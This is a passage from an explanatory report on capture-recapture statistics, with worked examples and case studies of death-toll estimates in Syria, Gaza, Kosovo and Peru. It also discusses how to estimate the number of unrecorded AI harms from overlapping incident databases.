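Missed matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low. The robot lists share 30 injuries, which gives an estimate of 360. Missing 6 of those matches would reduce the overlap to 24 and raise the estimate to 450. Wrongly matching 6 pairs of different injuries would increase the overlap to 36 and lower the estimate to 300.

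Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, measure these errors with two shares. Recall is the share of true matches that the procedure finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are true. It follows from the two-list formula that

estimate with errors = estimate with perfect matching × precision / recall

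If the procedure misses 6 of the 30 true matches, recall is 80% and the estimate rises from 360 to 360 / 0.8 = 450. If it also makes 6 false matches, a fifth of its matches are wrong, so precision is 80% too, but the estimate returns to 360. Errors that cancel like this are one way for poor matching to produce an accurate total. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017) found in simulations that the total can be fairly accurate even when the matching is not. However, it isn't safe to assume that the errors will cancel.

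The usual way to measure precision and recall is to have people check a sample of pairs, which is expensive. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) offers a simple corrected estimate, and its variance formula helps to decide how many pairs to check. Dasylva and colleagues try to avoid checking by hand. They start with the case where one list is a complete census, so every record on the other list has exactly one true partner. If a record has no match, the linkage missed its partner, and if it has three, at least two are false. The number of matches per record therefore gives information about both kinds of error. With two incomplete lists, a record may have no partner, so the method needs further assumptions. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates the total without classifying pairs as matches or non-matches.

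Many estimates treat the matching as correct. Sadinle instead generates many plausible matchings, estimates the total from each and averages the results, so that doubt about the matching widens the interval. If the robot lists had 24 certain matches and 6 doubtful ones, the plausible totals would run from 360 to 450 before allowing for chance.

Uncertainty about which records matched had a fairly small effect on the Salvadoran estimates. It accounted for 3% to 7% of the variance in the two-list estimates, and 12% when Sadinle used all three lists and averaged over several models. The choice of lists mattered far more. The three possible pairs gave totals of about 5,300, 7,900 and 15,100 killings. However, these lists had names, dates and places to compare, which AI databases often lack.

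### Matching AI incidents

In May 2024, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer and its deployer. Each database assigns its own identifiers, so these don't help to match records. Of the two, only the AI Incident Database had a field for the people harmed, and only AIAAIC had one for the country. Knowing the deployer narrows the possible matches only slightly, since Tesla alone accounted for 39 incidents. Dates are often unreliable too. *Whose Risks Count?* had to date 865 of the 1,901 incidents it analysed by the date under which a database listed them, because the records did not state when the harm began.

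The remaining way to match reports is to compare their text. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help the AI Incident Database's editors find existing incidents related in meaning to a new report. But related incidents may be separate events. Reports of two crashes involving the same car model can be almost identical, and Paeth and colleagues note that reports often lack the technical details that would tell the crashes apart.

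An incident can also have many reports. Abraham and colleagues found 565 reports of 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database. Grouping reports automatically can merge separate incidents or split one incident into several, as Zhang and colleagues found. They first let matches form chains, so that if report A matched B and B matched C, all three were counted as one incident. This put more than 260,000 reports into a single group. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which produced 476 groups on a test set with 351 known incidents.

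Splitting reports of the same incident into separate groups inflates a capture-recapture estimate. If one database's reports of a crash are put in one group and another database's reports of it in a second, one case found in both databases is counted as two cases, each found in only one.

*Whose Risks Count?* also prefers splitting to merging. It compares records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model decides which describe the same incident. The model's instructions are to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is reasonable for a catalogue but risky for capture-recapture. Missing one of the 30 matches between the robot lists adds 12 injuries to the estimate.

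An outsider can at least match the lists once with a strict rule and once with a lenient one, and publish both totals. HRDAG considers this kind of test a main advantage of automated matching, because software, unlike people, applies the same rule every time. The two totals may be far apart for lists as short as those of chatbot self-harm cases, where finding a second shared case halves the estimate.

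## Using three or more lists, as in estimates of war deaths

A third list can reveal some of the dependence that two lists leave unknown. Suppose three groups in another city record injuries from delivery robots: journalists (list A), a consumer office (list B) and a hospital (list C). Once somebody has matched their records, every injury falls into one of eight cells:

| On list A | On list B | On list C | Injuries |
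|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Yes | No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | No | 50 |
| No | No | Yes | 40 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

Lists A, B and C have 105, 92 and 77 entries, which cover 207 distinct injuries. A and B share 30 injuries, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from those two lists is 105 × 92 / 30, or 322. A and C give 323, and B and C give 322. The three estimates agree closely, but they would all be too low if every pair of lists were positively dependent.

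The hospital's list makes it possible to measure the dependence between the other two. Of its 77 injuries, 10 are on both A and B, 15 are on A only, 12 are on B only, and 40 are on neither. All four counts are known, so the odds ratio between A and B is 10 × 40 / (15 × 12), or about 2.2. At least among injuries that reached the hospital, the journalists and the consumer office tended to record the same ones.

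Among the injuries that the hospital missed, 60 are only on A, 50 are only on B and 20 are on both. If A and B were independent there, 60 × 50 / 20, or 150 injuries, would be on no list. If θ is 2.2 there too, the number is 333, and the total is 540 instead of 322. Writing 1 for "on the list" and 0 for "not on it", in the order A, B, C, the whole calculation is

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

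The answer is the same whichever list serves as the reference. It depends on θ being equal inside and outside the hospital's list, which nobody can check because one of the four numbers needed to calculate θ outside the list is missing. If θ were 1 among the injuries that the hospital missed, the total would be 357, and if it were 4, the total would be 807.

The estimate is also much less precise than one from two lists. Only 10 injuries are on all three lists, and each additional one would add 33 to the estimate of unlisted injuries. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 310 to 1,300, compared with 260 to 425 for lists A and B alone. The narrower interval assumes that A and B are independent, so it leaves out error from dependence between them, which may be the larger source of error.

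### Log-linear models

Statisticians usually make this calculation with a log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of the expected number of cases in each cell as a sum of terms:

log(expected cases) = base + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC

Each term applies only to cases on every list it names. For injuries on A and B but not C, the sum is base + A + B + AB. The single-letter terms reflect how long each list is, and the two-letter terms reflect dependence between pairs. AB is the logarithm of θ for lists A and B, so it is zero if they are independent. Only the base applies to injuries on none of the lists, so estimating it gives the missing number.

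Three lists give seven counts, just enough to estimate seven terms. An eighth term, ABC, would allow θ between A and B to differ inside and outside list C, but there is no eighth count to estimate it from. Leaving it out is an identifying assumption, meaning an untestable one that ties the unlisted cases to the listed ones.

More lists help, but the analyst still needs such an assumption. Each new list doubles the number of cells, as Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes explain in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*. Four lists give 15 observed cells and fifteen give 32,767, but the cell for deaths missing from every list is never observed. With four lists, an analyst can estimate three-way interactions between lists and has to leave out only the four-way interaction.

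Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes think the assumption is less demanding than it looks. With six lists, many known cases are missing from five, and it would be odd if the cases missing from all six were completely different from those. They make an exception for cases that could never have appeared on any list, such as killings in a region that none of the lists covered, because no model of the overlaps can estimate them.

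### Choosing and averaging models

An analyst can also leave out some of the pair terms, which amounts to assuming that those pairs are independent once the model has allowed for the others. Three lists allow eight models, and for the robot injuries they give these totals:

| Pairs with a dependence term | On no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 338 |
| A and B | 141 | 348 |
| A and C | 137 | 344 |
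| B and C | 136 | 343 |
| A and B, A and C | 167 | 374 |
| A and B, B and C | 160 | 367 |
| A and C, B and C | 150 | 357 |
| All three pairs | 333 | 540 |

The model with a dependence term only for A and B gives the same total as merging those two lists and comparing the result with C. Analysts can therefore use a dependence term instead of merging the lists. Researchers studying deaths in the Sudanese protests had three lists, two of which drew partly on social media. They included dependence terms for the months up to the end of February 2019 but could not do so for the whole period they studied.

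Model selection means picking one row of the table, often the one with the lowest score on Akaike's information criterion (AIC). AIC measures how badly a model fits the observed counts and adds a penalty of 2 for every term. The model with no dependence scores 10.7 here, and the model with all three pairs scores 14.0, even though it reproduces the seven counts exactly. The other six score between 12.5 and 14.3. An analyst who relied on AIC would report 338 injuries, but a good fit to the seven known counts cannot show that a model estimates the unknown eighth count correctly.

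Wesson et al. (2022) simulated five patterns of dependence among three lists in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*. The models that AIC selected gave accurate totals under only some of the patterns. Wesson et al. warn that the wrong model can give an implausible total.

Averaging the models' estimates avoids relying on a single model. A simple method gives models with higher AIC less weight. In the robot example, the model with no dependence gets about 34% of the weight and the model with all three pairs gets 7%, so the average is about 360 injuries, still far below 540. Averaging cannot fix an estimate if the most accurate model gets very little weight.

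The Human Rights Data Analysis Group has used a Bayesian method to average models, for example in a 2010 analysis with fifteen lists. Before seeing the overlaps, the analyst gives each model a weight based on how plausible it is, often the same weight for all. The analyst then adjusts the weights according to how probable the observed overlaps are under each model. Each model also produces a range of plausible totals. Combining these ranges by weight gives a single interval, which is wide when models with substantial weight disagree.

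The choice of models to average still matters. One Bayesian method that Wesson et al. tested, the decomposable graph approach, uses only models whose structure makes the calculation simple. With three lists, this excludes the model with all three pair terms. For the robot injuries, no average of the remaining seven models could exceed 374. The analysts who worked with Peru's truth commission also chose among those seven, but they picked the best-fitting model for each region instead of averaging.

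### Deaths in Syria

In *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention*, Price, Gohdes and Ball (2016) used lists from four Syrian organisations to estimate how many people died in government detention between March 2011 and December 2015. They started with 413,954 records of deaths of all kinds, including many duplicates. On a deliberately difficult set of test pairs, their matching software found 86% of the pairs that human reviewers considered matches, and 90% of the matches it made were correct.

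Some records did not show whether the person had died in detention or who was responsible. Price and colleagues predicted the missing information from the rest of each record, and did so 25 times to reflect the uncertainty. One of the 25 versions had 13,330 documented deaths in detention. Of these, 1,493 were on all four lists and 4,496 were on only one. An estimated 4,518 more deaths were on none of the lists, about a quarter of the documented and undocumented deaths combined.

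Averaged over the 25 versions, the estimate was 17,723 deaths, with a 95% interval of 13,409 to 18,713. The interval extends much further below the estimate than above it, which can happen when the combined models disagree. Its lower end is barely above the number already documented in that one version. Price and colleagues thought their estimate was probably too low because their strict definition of detention left out many soldiers shot in the field for refusing to fire.

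HRDAG later worked with the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on an estimate for the first ten years of the war. HRDAG's *Syria* gives a total of 306,887 civilian deaths, with an interval of 281,443 to 337,971. Individual records accounted for 143,350 of them, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights Briefing Shamdasani on Syria casualty figures*. The other 163,537, more than half the total, came from statistical estimates. Some of these estimates filled in missing details in existing records, and others covered deaths that were on no list.

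The eight sources did not all cover the same years. OHCHR's *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) explains that the Syrian government's records ended in November 2012 and OHCHR's own began in January 2019. No death could appear in both, and unless the model accounts for this, the lack of overlap would inflate the estimate of deaths missing from the lists.

### The Gaza estimate

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) uses three lists to estimate how many people died of traumatic injuries there between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Two lists came from the Palestinian Ministry of Health. One recorded bodies identified in hospitals and morgues, and the other came from an online survey in which people reported the deaths of relatives. The researchers compiled the third list from obituaries on social media. Jamaluddine told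 AFP that they used only deaths that relatives, hospitals or morgues had confirmed (Al-Monitor, 2025).

After filling in missing values statistically, Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted several models with different dependence terms. The models also included covariates, which are characteristics that help predict whether a death was listed. For example, if every list is more likely to include working-age men than small children, adding age to the model accounts for the resulting overlap, and the dependence terms only have to account for the rest.

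The models' average estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The choice of model made a large difference. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that the intervals from the plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths, a span of about 41,000, compared with about 23,000 for the averaged interval. Someone who did not trust the weights used in the average would have good reason to quote the wider range.

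Spagat and colleagues also object that the ministry produced two of the three lists, so the estimate is not independent of official figures. A dependence term can allow for families who, for example, skipped the online survey because a hospital had already registered the death, but it cannot correct for entries that the ministry might have invented or withheld. The third list, of obituaries, came from outside the ministry, but relatives who post an obituary may also be the people most likely to fill in a survey.

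eRaider's *Searching for high quality unbiased honest statistical research* is more critical. It reports that different combinations of the sources gave estimates of 44,130, 52,034 and 79,686 deaths, all outside the final interval, and concludes that the final estimate must be unreliable. But an estimate from two lists relies on those lists being independent, so estimates from different pairs should disagree if the lists in some pairs are more dependent than in others. The final estimate can also reasonably lie outside the range of the pairwise estimates. In the robot example, the three pairs gave 322 or 323, while the model with all three pair terms gave 540. The spread is better read as evidence that dependence matters in Gaza and that the result relies heavily on how the models handle it.

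Other errors could have moved the estimate in either direction. According to the journal's press release on Scimex, *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, the ministry's lists may include some deaths from other causes, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers excluded people reported missing, which would make it too low. The sources also spelled and translated names differently, which made the matching harder.

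### "41% under-reported" is not "41% higher"

Jamaluddine and colleagues concluded that the ministry had under-reported deaths by 41%. The ministry counted 37,877 deaths, 26,383 fewer than the study's estimate of 64,260. That difference is 41% of the estimate but 70% of the ministry's count, so the press release was wrong to describe the estimate as "41% higher" than the official count. The Reuters story *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study*, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2025), contained both versions of the 41% claim in its first few paragraphs.

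The mistake makes the undercount look much smaller. Adding 41% to the official figure gives about 53,400 deaths, almost 11,000 fewer than the study estimated. The correct method is to divide the official count by the share of deaths it includes, here 59%. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this when they calculate life expectancy in Gaza in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, and they correctly interpret the 41% as the share of deaths that went unreported.

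### A household survey as a check

A survey can check a capture-recapture estimate without using any of its lists. Spagat and colleagues organised interviews with 2,000 households in Gaza between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Each respondent listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and reported what had happened to each person. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

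The survey covers six more months than the capture-recapture study, so it makes more sense to compare how far the official count fell short of each estimate:

| | Capture-recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% interval | 55,298 to 78,525 | 63,600 to 86,800 |
| Official count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Official shortfall | 41% | 34.7% |
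| Shortfall at the ends of the interval | 32% to 52% | 23% to 43% |

Spagat and colleagues put the shortfall in the capture-recapture study at 39.1%, which would correspond to an official count of about 39,100. On either figure, the two shortfalls are close and their intervals overlap considerably, which Spagat and colleagues call a rare validation of both methods. A Middle East Eye headline repeated the earlier mistake by describing the death toll as a third higher than official figures, when the survey's estimate was 53% higher.

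The agreement is weaker if the survey has problems of its own. One interview team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Without that team, the estimate falls to 64,100 and the official count's shortfall to 23%. Spagat and colleagues kept the team's results because it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties.

The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin disputed this in a letter to the journal. They argued that interviewers had strayed from their assigned areas and that separated families might have reported the same death twice, according to Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. The survey tried to prevent double counting by asking only about people who had lived together before the war. Households in the sample were also smaller than average, which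 suggests that respondents did not add other relatives.

The objection about the teams is harder to dismiss. Writing in The Jewish Chronicle in July 2026, Zlochin pointed out that the team with the most deaths had recorded them in 10 of 20 households in one place, while another team a few buildings away had recorded none. He also questioned a second team, whose households averaged 2.8 people, compared with 5.5 across Gaza. Removing both teams lowers the survey's estimate by more than a fifth, which would put the official shortfall below 19%, though the survey's central estimate would still be above the official count. The researchers replied that they had noticed the anomalies early and that violence may really have been concentrated in some places. Zlochin is a party to the dispute, but his figures show that the survey's close match with the capture-recapture study depends on which teams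 are included.

The two methods could also agree because they miss the same people. If an entire household died, the survey had nobody to interview, and there may have been nobody to report the deaths to the ministry online or post an obituary. Dependence terms in a capture-recapture model would not necessarily account for such deaths, so both totals could be too low. The survey's interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on people displaced from there. Spagat and colleagues calculate that their estimate could rise by 7% to 27% if death rates were higher among those who stayed.

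The calculations by Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues do not provide a third check, because some of their assumptions about under-reporting come from earlier studies, including the capture-recapture one. Errors in that study therefore partly carry over into their results.

### A name-by-name count in Kosovo

In Kosovo, researchers could compare an estimate of killings with a later attempt to name every victim. In 2002, Ball and others estimated the number of killings between March and June 1999. They used three sets of interviews, conducted by an American lawyers' association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and records of exhumations for the war crimes tribunal. Together these four sources named 4,400 victims.

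The researchers compared the lists two at a time and found many positive dependences. They then examined three lists at a time and found that pair terms described these dependences well. They made separate estimates for different regions and periods, and used measures of fit to choose a model. They estimated that 10,356 people were killed, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122, and that more than half of the victims were on none of the four lists.

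The Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights organisation, later tried to compile a complete list. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes report that it had documented 9,030 killings and 1,200 missing people for the same months. If all the missing had died, the total would be 10,230, just 126 below the estimate. If none had, the total would be 9,030, just inside the lower end of the interval, and the estimate would be about 15% too high. Either way, the estimate was much closer to the total than the 4,400 names available in 2002.

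This is stronger evidence than the Gaza comparison because the later count did not depend on a sample of households. That count is still an imperfect standard because it could not include victims whom nobody remembered or reported. An accurate total also does not prove that the model was right, since errors can cancel each other out.

Kosovo and Gaza show that capture-recapture can give reasonably accurate estimates when most of the cases are missing or when one organisation controls two of three lists. They do not show how often it does, because estimates can be checked only where somebody later completes a survey or a count. Both also concern violent deaths, which relatives usually know about and often want recorded. A family may not know that a relative confided in a chatbot, and a third or fourth list may then miss the death for the same reason as the first two.

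## Cases with unequal chances of being recorded

Two lists can give a misleading total even when neither influences the other. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 harms. Half are conspicuous, and each of these has a 50% chance of being on list A and a separate 50% chance of being on list B. The other half are obscure and have a 5% chance of being on each list. The average counts are:

| | True number | On A | On B | On both | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
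|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| Obscure | 500 | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 500 |
| All cases pooled | 1,000 | 275 | 275 | 126.25 | 599 |

Separate estimates for the two groups add up to the true 1,000, but the pooled estimate is 599. Nearly all the shared cases are conspicuous, so list B contains 46% of list A's cases but only 27.5% of all cases. θ is about 3.3 in the pooled counts, although it is 1 within each group. Someone who has only the pooled counts can't tell whether this comes from unequal chances of being recorded or from dependence between the lists.

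The estimate is too low here because conspicuous cases are more likely than obscure ones to be on each list. If every case instead had a 20% chance of being on list B, the pooled estimate would be correct, at 275 × 200 / 55 = 1,000. If the obscure cases had a 50% chance of being on list B and the conspicuous ones 5%, the overlap would fall to 25 and the estimate would be too high, at 3,025.

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues consider unequal chances of being recorded the main problem in estimating war deaths. Communities tend to know adults better than children, and deaths in remote villages are reported less often than deaths in cities. A victim can also be easier for one project to find than for another, as in Guatemala.

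### Splitting cases into groups

The simplest remedy, called stratification, is to make a separate estimate for each group and add the estimates, as in the table. It requires a recorded characteristic, such as region or severity, that is closely related to a case's chance of being recorded. It corrects only for differences in that chance between groups.

Estimating each group separately also requires enough shared cases in every group. The lists share an average of 1.25 obscure cases, but the actual number varies. About 29% of the time they would share none, and the formula would give no answer. With 25 obscure cases on each list, one shared case would give an estimate of 625 and two would give 312. The separate estimate is therefore right on average only in theory and can be far off in any particular dataset, although the pooled estimate is stable but wrong.

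### Covariates

Splitting by age, sex and region at once soon produces hundreds of tiny groups. A covariate model instead estimates how the chance of being on each list changes with these characteristics, so it can use data from cases that are similar but not identical. With two lists, it still assumes that the lists are independent among cases with the same characteristics. That assumption fails if something missing from the records affects a case's chance of being on both lists. For deaths linked to chatbots, the missing factor might be whether the family hired a lawyer who contacted both a regulator and a newspaper.

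Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, use machine learning to estimate each case's chance of being recorded. Their method combines several estimated probabilities so that the total can be accurate even if some of those probabilities are poorly estimated. The method does not protect against a missing covariate. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) extends the approach to incomplete records and applies it to deaths in Gaza.

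### Latent-class models

Analysts can use a latent-class model when nobody recorded the characteristic that affects a case's chance of being listed. The model assumes that the cases belong to hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. It estimates the groups from the overlaps between lists. For example, if many cases are on nearly every list and many others are on only one, a mixture of conspicuous and obscure cases may fit well.

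Estimating the total number of cases takes several lists when the cases fall into hidden groups with different chances of being listed. With two groups and three lists, there are eight unknowns (six chances of being listed, the share of cases in the first group, and the total) but only seven counts, one for each combination of lists on which a case can appear. With four lists, there are ten unknowns and 15 counts.

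The analyst must also decide how many hidden groups there are. Daniel Manrique-Vallier's Dirichlet process mixture avoids fixing the number in advance. It allows infinitely many groups, but its prior assumes that most cases belong to a few, and it uses more only if they are needed to explain the overlaps between lists. Each group has its own chance of being on each list, so the model can handle victims who are easy for one organisation to find and hard for another. Many models from animal research cannot handle such cases, because they assume that an animal that is hard to catch is hard to catch every time.

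Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) acknowledge in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* that the model can go wrong if the dependence comes from list keepers passing cases to each other rather than from hidden groups. The model is also unreliable when a hidden group has hardly any cases on the lists, because so few cases give little evidence of the group's size.

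### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's method gives up on the total and estimates a minimum. It uses the number of times each case was recorded, such as the number of people who complained to a regulator about the same accident. If n is the number of distinct cases, f₁ the number recorded exactly once and f₂ the number recorded exactly twice, then

N ≥ n + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If complaints arrived independently and at the same average rate for every case, f₁² / (2 × f₂) would be the expected number of cases with no complaint. When the rates differ, the true number is higher.

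Suppose that 500 conspicuous cases attract an average of two complaints each and 500 obscure ones an average of 0.2. The regulator would hear of about 523 cases, with 217 reported once and 144 twice. The lower bound is then 687, which is valid but far below the true total of 1,000. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the method severely underestimates the total when capture is very unequal. According to *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009), Chao suggested using the bound as an estimate when few cases appear more than twice.

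When the number of lists is fixed at k, the added term must be multiplied by (k − 1) / k. For the two lists at the start of this section, this gives 599, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

The bound can be too high if poor records lead to missed matches, because each missed match turns one case recorded twice into two cases recorded once. Ten missed matches would raise the bound in the complaints example from 687 to about 744. The bound can also be too high if one complaint discourages others, for example because the regulator announces that it already knows about the accident. The original formula ignores covariates, but *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) describes a generalised version that can include both covariates and exposure.

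### The dispute over Peru

Between 1980 and 2000, Peru's government fought the Maoist guerrillas of the Shining Path. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later tried to establish how many people had died and who had killed them. It had six lists of victims: one from its own testimonies, and one each from the public ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations.

These lists differed in which victims they tended to include. In a slightly revised version of the data, the commission's own list had 9,034 killings by the Shining Path and 6,056 by the state. The other five lists together had 9,147 records of killings by the state but only 707 of killings by the Shining Path. The lists overlapped a lot for victims of the state but very little for victims of the Shining Path.

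Ball, Asher and colleagues made the commission's estimate in *How many Peruvians have died?* (2003). They merged the four smallest lists into one and divided the country into 59 regions. In most regions they still could not estimate Shining Path killings directly, so they estimated killings by the state and the Shining Path combined, then subtracted their estimate of killings by the state alone. They put records that did not name a perpetrator in the same category as killings by other groups.

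An estimated 69,280 people died, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,552. The Shining Path was responsible for an estimated 31,331 deaths (24,823 to 37,840), the state for 20,458 (17,023 to 23,893) and others for 15,967 (11,858 to 20,076). These three figures don't add up to the total because the total was estimated separately.

Subtraction provides more data, but any error in either estimate carries over into the Shining Path figure. The combined group also mixes victims who were more likely to appear on one list with victims who were more likely to appear on another, which can inflate an estimate, as in the example that gave 3,025. The log-linear models could correct for this only if their dependence terms captured it.

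In 2019, Silvio Rendon published a reanalysis that estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine regions with enough data and extrapolated to the rest. His main estimate was 18,341 (15,637 to 21,045), and his total for the whole conflict was about 48,000. If the commission's estimate for the state was right, this would reverse its finding that the Shining Path had killed more people than the state. Rendon also showed that the subtraction method predicted a negative number of Shining Path killings in 26 of the 58 regions for at least one combination of lists, and that it met the commission's own standards for a sound estimate in only one region.

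Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied that the direct estimate was too low to be true. Their main evidence was a government survey, the Census for Peace, which had recorded many more victims of the Shining Path. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* added the survey to the commission's data and statistically assigned a perpetrator to the records that named none. It counted 19,636 documented killings by the Shining Path, more than Rendon's estimate of all such killings, documented or not. Ball also argues, in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, that the nine regions were unrepresentative.

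Rendon answered that the merged data were provisional and that the count before assigning the unattributed records, 17,687, was much closer to his estimate than to the commission's 31,331. That closeness isn't a good defence, because a count of documented killings is a minimum and an estimate of the total ought to be higher. The documented count of 19,636 does lie within his interval, but even the top of that interval would leave only 1,409 killings undocumented, or 7%.

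The overlap between the sources makes such a small number unlikely. On this count, the commission's data contained 10,634 Shining Path killings, and the new survey recorded only 4,340 of them. The other 6,294 were only in the commission's data, and 9,002 were only in the survey. If the two sources were independent, both would have missed 6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340, or about 13,055 killings, for a total of 32,691. HRDAG warns that this is not a proper estimate because the sources were not independent. But for only 1,409 killings to be missing, θ would have to be about 0.11, which is very strong negative dependence. Missed matches could also have inflated the documented count, but HRDAG considers a large enough error unlikely.

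The reply is convincing about Rendon's number, but it doesn't show that subtraction was sound. Both methods were ways to cope with too little data on one group of victims. Direct estimation keeps those victims separate, which leaves tiny samples. Subtraction gives larger samples, but they mix people with very different chances of being recorded.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020), in their *Supplemental Materials*, used simulations to compare the two methods in Rendon's nine regions. The direct method had larger errors in six of them whenever the true number was more than 30% above the documented count. Rendon called this kind of argument circular, because a method that gives larger estimates will do better if the truth is assumed to be large. His objection has some merit for the simulation, but his estimates for five of the nine regions were also below the number of killings already documented.

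### Later estimates for Peru

With the new survey, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont had seven lists and 34,962 distinct victims, including enough killings by the Shining Path to estimate them directly. They used the Dirichlet process mixture and first grouped victims only by perpetrator, which gave an estimated total of 80,562 (67,470 to 111,808). Also grouping victims by region lowered the estimate to 64,212 (56,634 to 73,063) with 12 regions and 59,900 (56,518 to 67,089) with 26. Most of the first drop came from the estimate of killings by the state, which fell from 33,840 to 17,621.

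Choosing groups after seeing the results would have let the researchers influence the total. To prevent this, two of them ran the calculations while the third decided how to subdivide the regions without seeing the estimates.

The choice of model still mattered in some places. In central Ayacucho, where the Shining Path began its insurrection, there were 3,533 documented killings by the state. The latent-class model estimated a total of 4,367, and a log-linear model estimated 7,699. The researchers trusted the latent-class estimate more because the log-linear model fitted the observed overlaps badly.

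They then changed the model so that it assigned records without a named perpetrator to one of the known groups. In a few regions where many lists had no cases in common, the estimated total grew uncontrollably. They dealt with this by assuming in advance that victims' chances of being listed were more likely to be high than low. One version, the diffuse one, did so only in three problem regions, while the conservative version did so everywhere:

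| Estimate | Total | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission, 2003 | 69,280 (61,007 to 77,552) | 31,331 (24,823 to 37,840) | 20,458 (17,023 to 23,893) |
| Direct reanalysis, 2019 | About 48,000 | 18,341 (15,637 to 21,045) | – |
| Seven lists, conservative | 58,234 (56,741 to 61,289) | 33,736 (32,879 to 34,707) | 22,331 (21,223 to 25,357) |
| Seven lists, diffuse | 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387) | 34,267 (33,048 to 36,095) | 29,391 (25,114 to 38,400) |

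The researchers recommend the conservative version. They describe its assumption as mild, but it lowers the estimated total by more than 7,700. The diffuse estimate lies outside the conservative version's interval. The Shining Path figure hardly changes between the two versions, now that the data are no longer sparse. The probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is close to 100% in the conservative version and about 90% in the diffuse one.

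Covariate methods have also produced totals close to the commission's. The two-list method of Das, Kennedy and Jewell gave about 69,000. But *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* shows how fragile such results can be. It used the commission's older data, merged into three lists, and estimated how likely victims of a given age, sex and place were to have each pattern of overlap. Some of these probabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them made the total explode. Setting a minimum probability prevents this, but the result then depends on the minimum:

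| Minimum probability | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 million | 24,692 to 80.0 million |
| 1% | 121,733 | 24,692 to 456,336 |
| 4% | 69,970 | 64,528 to 75,413 |
| 10% | 52,215 | 51,073 to 53,356 |

The first estimate is larger than Peru's population in 1980. A minimum of 4% gives a total close to the commission's, but this only weakly supports the commission's figure, because the data give no reason to prefer 4% to 1% or 10%. The interval is narrowest under the strongest assumption.

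The preferred version compares only the commission's list with the ombudsman's, among victims missing from the other lists. It requires fewer combinations of lists to overlap and estimates 67,177 deaths (50,287 to 84,067) even with a minimum of 1%.

### Cases that no list can hold

All these remedies require every case to have some chance of being recorded. If the 500 obscure harms in the example at the start of this section had no chance at all, each list would have 250 cases, with 125 on both. The estimate would be 500, and there would be no sign in the overlap that another 500 people had been harmed.

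Manrique-Vallier and colleagues think that this requirement is usually easy to meet for war deaths, since it is implausible that somebody could die or disappear unnoticed. But many AI harms go unnoticed. For example, a job applicant may never find out that software rejected them. An investigation might show that the software treats some applicants unfairly, but it would not list everyone the software rejected. The employer's log may be the only record of the individual decisions.

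Private settlements can also keep a case out of court files and newspapers if the company pays the injured person before anyone files a lawsuit and the agreement requires silence. The case could still appear in a hospital's records or a mandatory crash report, so whether an outsider can count it depends on which lists they have.

*From Incidents to Insights* states that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that the database probably leaves out harms nobody has yet clearly described or investigated. A harm covered only by a local paper in another language may have almost no chance of being included until an editor looks for it, as happened with the manipulated videos in Kosovo. A list of complaints to Kosovo's regulator could include such cases, but a second English-language database probably would not.

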